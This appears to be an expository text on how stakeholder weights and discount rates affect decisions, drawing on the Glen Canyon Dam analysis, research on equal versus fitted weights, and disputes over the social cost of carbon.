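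Runge and colleagues also had 112 projections of river flow under climate change, but they did not run their models on them. Instead, they gave more weight to the drier sequences from the historical record, and the ranking of alternatives under the lead agencies' weights stayed the same. However, about 30% of the projections were drier than the driest historical sequence, so reweighting could not show how the strategies would perform in those conditions.

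The average scores also don't show how close many strategies were. Under the lead agencies' weights, D4 had the highest average, but each of the next nine strategies matched or beat it under some sequence of water and sediment. For most agencies, between 2 and 11 strategies were effectively tied. Choosing the wrong one among them therefore matters less, but knowing which strategy ranked first is also less informative than knowing the scores.

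### What the weights may have missed

Each agency gave exact weights, so the analysis captures disagreement between agencies but not doubt within any of them. Such internal doubt was the only kind of value ambiguity that the crayfish study measured. Some of the organisations that declined to take part did not want to make an explicit value judgement about every goal. Others distrusted the method or doubted that numbers could represent everything at stake. They also feared that the analysis would determine the decision instead of informing it.

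The 13 that declined included four tribal organisations, the federal agency that sells the dam's power, and bodies representing the other six states that share the river. Their weights could have favoured strategies that no participant liked best. The scores also omitted some goals. Many tribes regard the canyons as sacred and the river as a living being, and the planners found no adequate measure for either belief. They discussed such goals in the written environmental assessment.

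Even the weights that agencies did provide partly reflect their opinions of the measures, not just their values. CREDA wrote that the organisers had advised participants to give a very low or zero weight to any measure they thought unsuitable. The Salt River Project gave zero to the tribal measures because it thought they represented tribal interests badly, though it said those interests deserved recognition. It also gave zero to sediment, which it considered only a means to goals it had already scored. A reader who saw only the zeros could easily conclude that the utility cared about neither tribal interests nor sediment.

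The utility's equal weights for electricity and capacity are also puzzling because they make a dollar of capacity worth twice as much as a dollar of electricity. The range was $80 million for electricity and $40 million for capacity. This could be the common mistake of ignoring ranges when setting weights. But the power bodies also thought that the analysts had undervalued capacity, and a higher weight would be one way to correct for that. In that case, the weights partly reflect a factual disagreement about the cost of a gas plant rather than a value judgement.

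Runge and colleagues acknowledge the usual limits of adding up scores and also worry about double counting. Some participants may have given weight to trout moving downstream because trout eat chub, although the number of chub already had its own weight. The measures for sand, camping areas and wind-blown sediment rise and fall together, so moving weight from one to another makes little difference.

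Two Arizona agencies stated that their weights did not represent the whole state's policies. The Department of Water Resources said that Alternative E, which the seven river states had designed together, reflected its priorities more accurately than the weights did. The two agree quite well, since a version of E ranked first under the department's weights among the strategies that existed before the hybrid. CREDA's weights likewise favoured a version of the alternative it had proposed. These matches are some evidence that the weights captured what the agencies wanted, despite the disclaimers.

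### After the decision

The Secretary of the Interior adopted Alternative D in December 2016. Drought later lowered Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, so warmer water from nearer the surface began to reach the turbines. In 2022, biologists found young smallmouth bass in the river below the dam. These non-native predators breed in warm water and threaten the chub. In 2024, the department amended its plan to let operators cool the river with deeper water from the reservoir. This water goes through pipes that bypass the turbines, so it generates no electricity.

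Runge and colleagues had left non-native warm-water fish out of the decision analysis because the alternatives were almost equally suitable for those fish. They had also not modelled the driest futures. Including bass might not have changed the choice of Alternative D, since none of the 19 strategies was designed to keep the river cold when the reservoir was low, but it could have given the planners a reason to design such a strategy. Whether to use it depends on how bass respond to colder water and how much electricity people are willing to give up to protect the chub.

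## Equal weights against fitted weights: when weights matter little

The best strategy for Glen Canyon Dam depended on whose weights the analysts used. Research that began in psychology suggests such cases may be unusual, because weighted sums often rank people or options in nearly the same order whatever the weights are.

The psychologist Dawes brings together much of the evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict an outcome as closely as possible, usually by regression, and "improper" otherwise. Improper weights might come from intuition, be equal, or even be random.

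### Predicting with the wrong weights

Dawes used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 of their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, though only 23 students had comparable scores. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Predictions that used weights fitted to half the students had a correlation of 0.38 on new cases, compared with 0.48 for predictions that used equal weights.

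This was one of five studies that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compared in 1974. Two of the five used the same 90 students with different judges, so the table combines them. All the figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| Outcome | Human judges | Weights inferred from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
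| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.50 and 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Dawes and Corrigan set the sign of each random weight so that its predictor counted in the right direction, and drew only the size by chance. They did this 10,000 times for each study. On average, these weights did about as well as the ones inferred from the judges' own decisions, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which predictors to use but bad at combining them.

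Equal weights beat the judges every time, but they did not always beat fitted weights. Fitted weights did clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors. The Illinois study had only nine students per predictor. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones. With fewer cases, a regression partly fits chance features of the sample. Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science"* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, because equal weights may be wrong but do not change from one sample to the next. Equal weights therefore succeed partly because the right weights are hard to estimate, so their success does not show that the right weights would be useless.

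Dawes's simplest model subtracts a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they fought, while all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love. Harford still uses the model in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) to illustrate how well a crude model can work.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argues that equal weights lose little even when the right weights are known. Suppose the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, and each correct weight is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. An error of y in one weight then reduces the explained share of the outcome's variance by y². The expected loss from using 0.5 for all k predictors is k/48 of the variance. Wainer gives k/96 because the proof omits a factor of two. With three predictors, the right weights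 would explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would explain about 6 percentage points less.

The loss is small partly because Wainer assumes that no weight is more than three times another. That may be reasonable for predictors, since a researcher can drop the weak ones. But the weights people give their values can differ much more. The crayfish expert, for example, gave cost at most a tenth of the weight of feasibility.

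### The flat maximum

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, explain why moderate mistakes often cost so little. Suppose a volunteer has to say which of two objects is brighter, and earns a cent for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. She should name the first object whenever she thinks its chance of being brighter is above 0.5. Suppose she uses some other cutoff, c. If every chance from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, her average earnings in cents are

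0.75 − (c − 0.5)²

With a cutoff of 0.25 or 0.75, she earns only about 8% less than she could have. She picks the less likely answer only when the chance lies between her cutoff and 0.5, and many of those cases are close calls. A graph of her earnings against the cutoff is nearly level around its peak, so researchers call this a "flat maximum".

The same reasoning applies to weights when there are many closely spaced options. Slightly wrong weights lead to a neighbouring option that is almost as good. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) presents this as an advantage, because people can then choose whichever model is cheapest and easiest to use. When there are only a few options, there may be no close neighbour, and a small error can lose more value.

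### Why the correlation between attributes matters

Suppose each option has scores A and B on two attributes. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the total can be written as

wA + (1 − w)B = ½(A + B) + (w − ½)(A − B)

The term ½(A + B) is the total under equal weights, and the rest is the effect of weighting the attributes unequally. If A and B have equal variance, their sum and their difference are uncorrelated. How much the weights matter therefore depends on how widely the options differ in A − B compared with A + B.

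When the attributes have a strong positive correlation, an option that is good on one tends to be good on the other. The options then differ mostly in A + B, and a higher sum raises an option's score under any set of weights. When the correlation is strongly negative, the sums are similar and the options differ mostly in A − B. The table shows this for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with each attribute's variance set to 1.

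| Correlation between A and B | Variance due to A + B | Variance due to A − B | Correlation with equal-weight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.900 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.86 |
| −0.8 | 0.100 | 0.324 | 0.49 |

The last column is the square root of the share of variance due to A + B. If r is the correlation between the attributes, this gives

√[(1 + r) / (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − r))]

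which agrees with a formula derived by McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. If r is zero or more, the result never falls below 0.71, even for someone who cares about only one attribute.

Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found that the choice of weights also made little difference with more attributes. Newman gave the least important attribute a weight of 1, the next 2, and so on. With up to ten uncorrelated attributes, the resulting scores correlated at least 0.89 with equal-weight scores.

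### Options that survive a first screening

McClelland accepts these results for prediction but argues that they do not apply to most decisions. Someone who wants a single option can discard any that another option matches or beats on every attribute. With two attributes, any remaining option that is better on one must be worse on the other. This screening can therefore turn a positive correlation between the attributes into a negative one. Many attributes conflict even before screening. For example, faster ways of getting to work tend to cost more, and the Glen Canyon strategies that build the most beaches generate less valuable electricity.

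McClelland examined how strong the correlation between two attributes might be by spreading options evenly along curves that represented trade-offs from severe to weak. The correlations ranged from −1 to −0.73. On a quarter circle, which represents a moderate trade-off, the correlation was −0.93. At that correlation, scores under weights of 0.75 and 0.25 correlated only about 0.35 with equal-weight scores.

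The loss from choosing with equal weights was much smaller than that figure suggests. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would like the option at (0.95, 0.32) best, and its utility is 0.79. Equal weights select (0.71, 0.71), which has a utility of 0.71 for her, so she keeps 90% of what she could have had. Reversing her weights would cost her 40%. But if her lower weight is really 0.25, any estimate of it between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95%. So the flat maximum still helps in this case, as long as the weights are in roughly the right order. (These percentages count the worst level of each attribute as zero, and a different zero would change them.)

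Equal weights can also lead to a poor choice when their scores correlate highly with those from the decision maker's own weights. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, made up eight cars with random scores on four attributes. All the correlations between attributes were positive until they removed four cars that were each worse than some other car on every attribute, which left one pair of attributes with a correlation of −0.89. For a buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, equal weights gave scores that correlated 0.90 with her own but selected a car worth 17% less to her than her favourite.

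They also report a larger simulation by David Seaver from 1973, with 1,000 options and five attributes. Seaver compared equal weights with a steep set of weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75 over all the options, but 0.51 over the 100 that remained after screening. Scores from a gentler set of weights in the same order, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, had a correlation of 0.96 with the steep set's scores, even over those 100 options.

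Knowing only the order of the weights may therefore be enough for many decisions. A later simulation, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, added random errors to people's judgements of weights. In some conditions, asking for the ratios between weights led to better decisions than asking only for their order, so more precise weights can still be worth some effort.

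Results from real decisions are mixed. Newman compared 24 cars on 11 attributes, using weights from the Automobile Club of Southern California. A Volvo scored highest under the club's weights, with 68 points. A BMW scored highest under equal weights, but it had only 59 points under the club's weights, 13% fewer than the Volvo. Among cars under $5,000, the same Datsun came first under both sets of weights. Stillwell and Edwards reanalysed seven plans for desegregating schools in Los Angeles, none of which was worse than another on every criterion. Equal weights changed the order of the plans but not which one came first.

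### Bullets for the Denver police

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they considered more likely to stop someone from shooting back. Opponents said these bullets caused far worse injuries. According to Dawes, researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The resulting choice was more effective than the standard bullet and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

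Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, while McClelland uses the same data to argue against them. The correlation between stopping power and avoiding severe injury was −0.98. Only three of the 80 bullets could be best under any additive weights. McClelland rescaled their scores to a range of 0 to 1.

| Weight on stopping power | Stopping power of best bullet | Avoidance of severe injury |
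|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. For someone who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7, that bullet is worth 0.45 and the most powerful one is worth 0.70, so choosing the middle bullet loses about 35% of the value. There is no neighbouring option that would reduce the loss.

Both interpretations are partly right. The council could reject the standard bullet without weights, because the new one was better in both respects, but it needed weights to choose among the bullets that no other bullet beat on both. Equal weights led to a compromise that people accepted, but they did not show that either side was wrong about how much stopping power matters.

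### Prediction and choice

In the studies of students, grades did not depend on the weights, so researchers could wait for the grades and see which weights predicted them best. The town council cannot learn from any later event what a flooded home is worth, because its weights are part of what it means by a better outcome.

Equal weights are also a value judgement. If the council gave equal weight to spending £2 million and to losing 40 homes, it would be valuing each home at £50,000. In prediction, researchers standardise the variables first and can check whether the predictions are accurate. In a choice between values, standardising would make the value placed on a home depend on the spread of the available options.

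Equal weights predict well partly because they avoid estimation errors. People's reports of their own values also contain errors, but these may be small compared with the disagreement between people. In a study of nuclear waste sites that Stillwell and Edwards reanalysed, ten experts from eight countries judged the weights twice. The correlation between an expert's first and second answers averaged 0.93, while the correlation between different experts' weights averaged only 0.39. Setting all the weights equal would remove some noise from each expert's answers, but it would also remove the much larger differences between experts.

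The prediction results carry over better when people choose many options from a large pool. A department that admits 30 students cannot reject an applicant just because someone else is better on every measure, since it may have room for both. The positive correlation between test scores and grades therefore remains useful, and many sets of weights will admit mostly the same people. McClelland's argument about screening is strongest when people can choose only one option, such as one bullet or one way of running a dam.

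An analyst can test directly whether the weights matter instead of guessing from correlations. McClelland recommends listing the options that survive screening and the sets of weights that seem plausible, then finding the best option under each set. The analyst then calculates how much utility that option would keep if each of the other sets were the right one. If the losses are all small, more precise weights are not worth the trouble. If some are large, the people involved can see which disagreements about weights cause them.

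## The social cost of carbon: disagreement about discounting

The social cost of carbon is the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will cause, added up over all future years and expressed as a sum of money today. Governments compare it with the cost of avoiding the tonne. If the social cost is $100, a regulation is worthwhile only if it cuts emissions for less than $100 a tonne.

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which link a simple model of the climate to a simple model of the world economy. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The analyst forecasts emissions from projections of population and income, then uses a climate model to calculate changes in temperature and sea level. Damage functions convert these changes into monetary losses. The analyst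 runs the model with and without a small extra pulse of emissions, and the difference in losses is the damage the pulse does each year. Finally, the analyst discounts the damage, giving a dollar of loss less weight the later it occurs.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that much of the damage it causes comes a century or more from now. Over that time, small differences in the annual discount rate compound into very large differences in the weight given to that damage.

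### Where the discount rate comes from

The standard approach adds up the utility of average consumption, c, in every year t, and gives later utility less weight:

W = the sum, over all years t, of U(c_t) × e^(−δt)

The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the rate at which a person's wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. The utility function is usually U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of c when η is 1. An extra dollar then adds c^(−η) to utility, so it is worth less to the rich than to the poor, and the difference is greater when η is higher. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, illustrate η with a transfer in which a rich person gives up a dollar for someone half as rich, but part of it is lost on the way. The transfer increases total utility if more than 50 cents arrives when η = 1, or more than 25 cents when η = 2.

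Losing a dollar in year t lowers W by c_t^(−η) × e^(−δt), and losing a dollar today lowers it by c_0^(−η). The ratio of these two amounts is what the future dollar is worth today. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the ratio is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the discount rate for money is

r = δ + ηg

δ and η are value judgements, while g is a forecast. The best-known disagreement is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern used a δ of 0.1% and, in his main analysis, an η of 1, while Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. The table applies their parameters to $1,000 of damage in 100 years, assuming that consumption grows by 1.3% a year.

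| Parameters | δ | η | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249 |
| Stern's δ, Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $70 |
| Nordhaus's δ, Stern's η | 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $63 |
| Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $18 |

At this growth rate, the disagreement about η matters about as much as the better-known one about δ. If growth is 1.75%, Nordhaus's parameters give a discount rate of 5%, and the same damage is worth $7.60.

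Stern's δ combines a value judgement with an estimate of extinction risk. He thought that wellbeing should count equally whenever it occurs, and set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out for reasons other than climate change. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) equates this to a 9.5% risk of extinction over a century. Many philosophers agree with Stern that a higher δ would discriminate against people for being born later. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that with a δ of zero, tiny benefits to endless future generations could justify enormous sacrifices now.

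Stern's estimate of the social cost of carbon was more than ten times Nordhaus's. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) quotes Robert Pindyck's view that Stern would have found a low cost with Nordhaus's discounting assumptions, and Nordhaus a much higher one with Stern's. The paper describes such a dispute as "not really uncertainty at all, but rather disagreement about values".

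### How much the facts matter

Rennert and colleagues ran one model 10,000 times at each of four discount rates, varying economic growth, emissions, the climate's response and the damage. The discount rate in each run also depends on growth, so the rates in the table are near-term averages.

| Discount rate | Mean cost per tonne | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12 to $197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23 to $280 |
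| 2% | $185 | $44 to $413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94 to $626 |

At a 2% discount rate, the top of the range is more than nine times the bottom, whereas halving the rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the mean less than fourfold. By this measure, uncertainty about the facts matters more here than disagreement about the rate. But the rates in this table are much closer together than 1.4% and 5%, and regulators usually base their decisions on the mean. If a rule costs $150 a tonne, a regulator who uses 2% will adopt it and one who uses 2.5% will not, however wide the ranges are. The factual uncertainty could affect either decision only if someone reduced it beforehand.

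Much of the factual range comes from the damage estimates. At a 2% discount rate, farming accounts for an average of $84 of the $185, but estimates range from a gain of $23 to a loss of $263. The model also leaves out conflict, migration, biodiversity and lost productivity at work, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is another uncertain input. In *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, Hogan and Wagner (2020) replaced the single value of 3.1°C in Nordhaus's DICE model with five possible values, from 2.43°C with a probability of 0.5 to 16.15°C with a probability of 0.02. The social cost of carbon for 2015 rose only from $31 to $35, and it fell to $29 once they accounted for how long extreme warming would take. Changing a parameter for people's willingness to shift consumption over time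 had a much larger effect, raising the cost from $30 to $137. In the formula for r, that change is like lowering η from 1.45 to 0.67.

This comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The $35 is an average over the five sensitivities, so it does not show what the cost would be if people knew the sensitivity was 2.43°C or 6.05°C. In Hogan and Wagner's model, people learn the true value around 2060, and the costs then diverge widely. Their result shows only that a small chance of extreme warming hardly affects today's cost in DICE, not that climate sensitivity hardly matters.

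### Which inputs explain the spread

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and worked out which inputs explained the differences between them.

| Input | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model and uncertainty between models | 24% |
| Whether damage slows economic growth for good | 13% |
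| Climate and carbon cycle | 7% |
| Damage function | 6% |
| Population and economic projections | 5% |
| Whether people learn more over time | 5% |
| How far other goods can make up for lost nature | 5% |
| η | 4% |
| Extra weight on losses to the poor | 3% |

Discounting is the largest single source of the explained variance. Discounting, η and the weight on losses to the poor together account for about a third of it, while the inputs that mainly concern facts and modelling account for about 60%. This division between values and facts is rough, because models can differ in their value assumptions as well as in their economics.

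These shares also depend on what researchers chose to vary. Moore and colleagues removed the differences between papers' average estimates, so a paper that used the same discount rate throughout contributes nothing to discounting's share. If more researchers had tried both Stern's parameters and Nordhaus's, that share would probably have been higher than 25%, even if nobody's values had changed.

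They also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies. The 48 who answered in full put the average published cost at $60 and their own best estimate at $142. They attributed $13 of the $82 gap to δ and η, $16 to the damage function alone, and most of the rest to features missing from the models, such as tipping points and lasting harm to growth. These experts therefore thought the literature's main faults were in its modelling of damage.

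Moore and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate what the literature would show if its methods and discount rates matched experts' views. The resulting mean is $284 a tonne, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. This range reflects disagreement about values as well as uncertainty about the climate and the economy. The discount rates come from a survey of economists, so the calculation in effect assigns each rival valuation a probability based on how many experts hold it.

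Rennert and colleagues also break down the increase from DICE's cost of $44 to their preferred estimate of $185. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% accounts for $105 of the increase, or 74%. But they made this change last, after better climate modelling and new damage functions had already raised the cost to $80. The contributions are much more even in proportional terms, since the earlier changes multiplied the cost by 1.8 and the lower rate multiplied it by 2.3.

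### Discounting changes which facts matter

The importance of uncertain facts and the importance of unsettled values depend on each other, so an analyst cannot add up the shares due to each. Suppose a tonne of emissions will do between $50 and $150 of damage in 10 years, and between $500 and $1,500 in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1.4%, the present value of the later damage has a range of $249, and that of the earlier damage has a range of only $87. At 5%, the ranges are less than $8 for the later damage and $61 for the earlier damage. Someone who discounts at 1.4% should therefore want research on the distant future, while someone who discounts at 5% should want research on the next decade.

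Anthoff and Tol (2011), in *The Uncertainty about the Social Cost of Carbon*, found this pattern in FUND, a model that divides the world into 16 regions and damage into many types. They calculated the average cost for nine combinations of δ and η, and their results run from $771 down to −$0.79 per tonne of carbon. The table divides these figures by 3.67 to give the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

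| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | $210 | $78 | $31 |
| δ = 1% | $46 | $19 | $8 |
| δ = 3% | $2.60 | $0.70 | −$0.20 |

The negative figure means an extra tonne would do slightly more good than harm. FUND includes some early benefits of emissions, such as faster crop growth, and these outweigh the later damage when it is heavily discounted.

Anthoff and Tol then ranked more than 800 uncertain inputs by how far the cost moves when an input changes by a typical amount and the others stay fixed. These are some of the ranks with η at 1.5:

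| Input | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How steeply demand for cooling rises with temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deaths from cold in Southeast Asia, under-65s | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| Migration from North Africa to Eastern Europe | 6 | 9 | 150 |
| Effect of carbon dioxide on crop growth in Southeast Asia | 579 | 145 | 2 |

Migration matters more to people with a low δ than to people with a high δ, because the sea will keep rising for centuries. The effect on crops matters less to them, because it levels off and farming's share of the economy shrinks. The ranking comes from one model and assumes that small changes have proportional effects, so the exact positions are not very reliable. But cooling demand and climate sensitivity rank near the top across the range of δ, so research on them would be useful to people on either side of the dispute.

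How much economic growth affects the discount rate depends on η. Rennert and colleagues project average growth of 0.17% to 2.7% a year between 2020 and 2300. The discount rate could then be about 0.3% to 2.8% with Stern's parameters and about 1.8% to 6.9% with Nordhaus's, a range twice as wide.

Richer people also have more to lose. If climate change costs people a fixed share s of their income in year t, the present value of the loss is

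s × c_0 × (c_t/c_0)^(1−η) × e^(−δt)

With η = 1, growth does not affect the present value of a loss, because the larger loss exactly offsets the heavier discounting. With η = 2, raising growth from 1.3% to 2% roughly halves the present value of a loss 100 years away. Two people who agree on every forecast but choose different values of η could therefore disagree about whether better growth forecasts would help. Rennert and colleagues value deaths in proportion to income, although not all damage rises proportionally with it.

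### Reading the rate from markets

Nordhaus argued that economists should take the discount rate from market returns, which would make it a fact they could measure. If investments earn 5% a year, $100 invested today grows to about $13,150 in 100 years. Spending the $100 to prevent $1,000 of damage in 100 years therefore seems to leave future people much worse off than investing it would. This argument does not require the present generation to care less about later ones.

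The investment compensates the people who suffer the damage only if someone makes it, leaves it alone for a century and gives them the proceeds. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a dilemma from the economist Amartya Sen about policies whose winners could compensate the losers. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the policy needs no further defence, but if they don't, the losers are still worse off and it is little comfort to them that the winners could have paid.

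Market rates also cannot determine δ and η separately. A return of 4% with growth of 2% fits both a δ of zero with an η of 2 and a δ of 2% with an η of 1. If growth later slows to 1%, the first pair gives a discount rate of 2% and the second 3%, so $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $138 today under the first and $52 under the second. Economists can look for further evidence in how people save and invest, but Hogan and Wagner report that reviews of this research find no single correct value for people's willingness to shift consumption over time. Changing this parameter raised their estimate from $30 to $137. They add that society's attitude to inequality between generations may reasonably differ from individuals' attitudes to their own spending.

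Rennert and colleagues chose a 2% discount rate partly because real interest rates had fallen over several decades, and partly because 2% was a typical answer in a survey of economists. They then set δ at 0.2% and η at 1.24 to match the behaviour of interest rates and growth. Interest rates have since risen, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues point out, so the same method could now give a lower social cost without any change in climate science or in anyone's ethical views. The lower figure would be reasonable if the money for cutting emissions would otherwise be invested for the people harmed, since those investments would now earn more. If it would not, using the market rate to weigh the interests of people who cannot yet trade in the market is a value judgement, even though the rate itself is a fact.

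### Combining many discount rates into one

Heal and Millner (2014) treat δ as an ethical judgement on which reasonable people can differ. They propose weighting each view by the share of the population that holds it and deriving a single rate for the group.

They imagine a planner who divides each year's total consumption among people with different values of δ. The division must be efficient, so that nobody could gain without someone else losing. This requires w_i × e^(−δ_i t) × c_i^(−η) to be the same for everyone in any given year, where w_i is the weight on person i's view and c_i is that person's consumption. Solving for c_i shows that each person's consumption is proportional to

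y_i(t) = (w_i × e^(−δ_i t))^(1/η)

Patient people therefore receive a growing share over time. The group's own rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by these shares:

δ*(t) = the sum of δ_i × y_i(t), divided by the sum of y_i(t)

Suppose half the population agrees with Stern's δ of 0.1% and half with Nordhaus's 1.5%.

| Years from now | Group's δ if η = 1 | Group's δ if η = 2 | Patient half's share of consumption if η = 2 |
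|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 0.56% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.18% | 0.38% | 80% |
| 300 | 0.12% | 0.25% | 89% |

The group's rate starts at the average and falls towards the lowest rate that anyone holds, even if few people hold it, though the fall then takes longer. With η at 2, if only 1% of the population had a δ of 0.1%, they would receive half of all consumption after about 330 years.

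Heal and Millner tested the equal split between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates in a version of DICE, for values of η from 1 to 3. The combined rate always gave a social cost of carbon between those from the two original rates. The gap between the original two costs narrowed as η rose, but even at η = 3, Stern's δ gave a cost 74% higher than Nordhaus's.

The method assumes that everyone shares the same η, although Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about its value too. Heal and Millner say that η can also vary between people, but that the group's rate then has no simple formula. The method also requires someone to find out how many people hold each view. In their 2017 chapter, Heal and Millner acknowledge that combining people's views raises new ethical questions.

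The division of consumption is harder to accept. It suits people who differ about when they themselves want to consume, because the more patient can consume later. But Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how much other people's wellbeing should count. Giving Stern's supporters more consumption in the twenty-third century would not settle that disagreement, and people with different discount rates would still share one climate.

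A falling rate can also lead later planners to abandon projects that earlier ones began. With η at 2, the group applies a δ of 0.56% to the year a century from now. If a new planner starts over in that year with equal weights, the rate for that year goes back up to 0.80%, and some of the first planner's projects may no longer seem worth continuing. Later planners will stick to the first plan only if they keep the original weights, which give the impatient less and less influence.

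Replacing the set of rates with one rate also hides how the decision depends on δ. Suppose a measure costs $50 now and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years, with growth at 1.3% and η at 2. The prevented damage is worth about $70 with Stern's δ, $18 with Nordhaus's and $40 with the group's rate, so the group would reject the measure. An analyst who kept the whole set would report that the measure is worthwhile for anyone whose δ is below about 0.44%. The population would split evenly on the measure, which is useful to know before a vote. The combined rate does give a definite answer, which a regulator may need.

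### How often studies vary their ethical assumptions

Zito Guerriero and colleagues used a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. About 60% of the studies from the 2000s gave results for more than one discount rate, while about half of those from 2015 to 2025 used only one. If a study varies climate sensitivity and damage but not the discount rate, its range of estimates shows only factual uncertainty, though readers could easily mistake it for the full range.

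Studies also vary less than they used to in how they treat inequality. Almost 40% of those from 2000 to 2005 used equity weights, which count a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one, but fewer than 5% did between 2020 and 2025. Yet the term ηg already rests on the idea that a dollar is worth less to richer people. Most studies therefore discount losses to future people because they will be richer, but not losses to people who are richer now. Applying the idea consistently can make a large difference. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite research in which equity weights raised the social cost of carbon eightfold.

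The value of a life is another ethical choice. Many studies value lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which depends on income. On that basis, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. In one study in the review, giving every life the same value raises the social cost from $237 to $380.

### Official values in the United States

American agencies have used estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Under Barack Obama, an interagency working group calculated values at constant discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, with 3% as the central rate. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* gives a range of $42 to $190 a tonne for the official figure under Obama and Joe Biden. Biden re-established the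 working group early in his term, and its most widely cited value was $51, at a rate of 3%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later raised the figure to $190. Its new analysis used lower discount rates, improved the climate modelling and took fuller account of uncertainty, so the increase reflects both values and facts.

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), that disbanded the working group and withdrew its guidance. A White House memo of 5 May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), repeats the order's complaint that the calculation has "a poor basis in empirical science". According to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025), the memo tells agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage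 unless a statute plainly requires it. Argus Media quotes the memo's prediction that such cases will be "few to none". The White House still listed the memo in July 2026. In February 2026 the EPA also revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (Daly, 2026) describes as the legal basis for nearly all climate regulation under the Clean Air Act.

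The memo's argument is that the facts are too uncertain. But leaving climate damage out of a cost-benefit comparison has the same effect as valuing it at zero. In Rennert and colleagues' model, even the low end of the range at a 3% discount rate is $12. Anthoff and Tol's results are close to zero only when δ is 3%, twice Nordhaus's rate.

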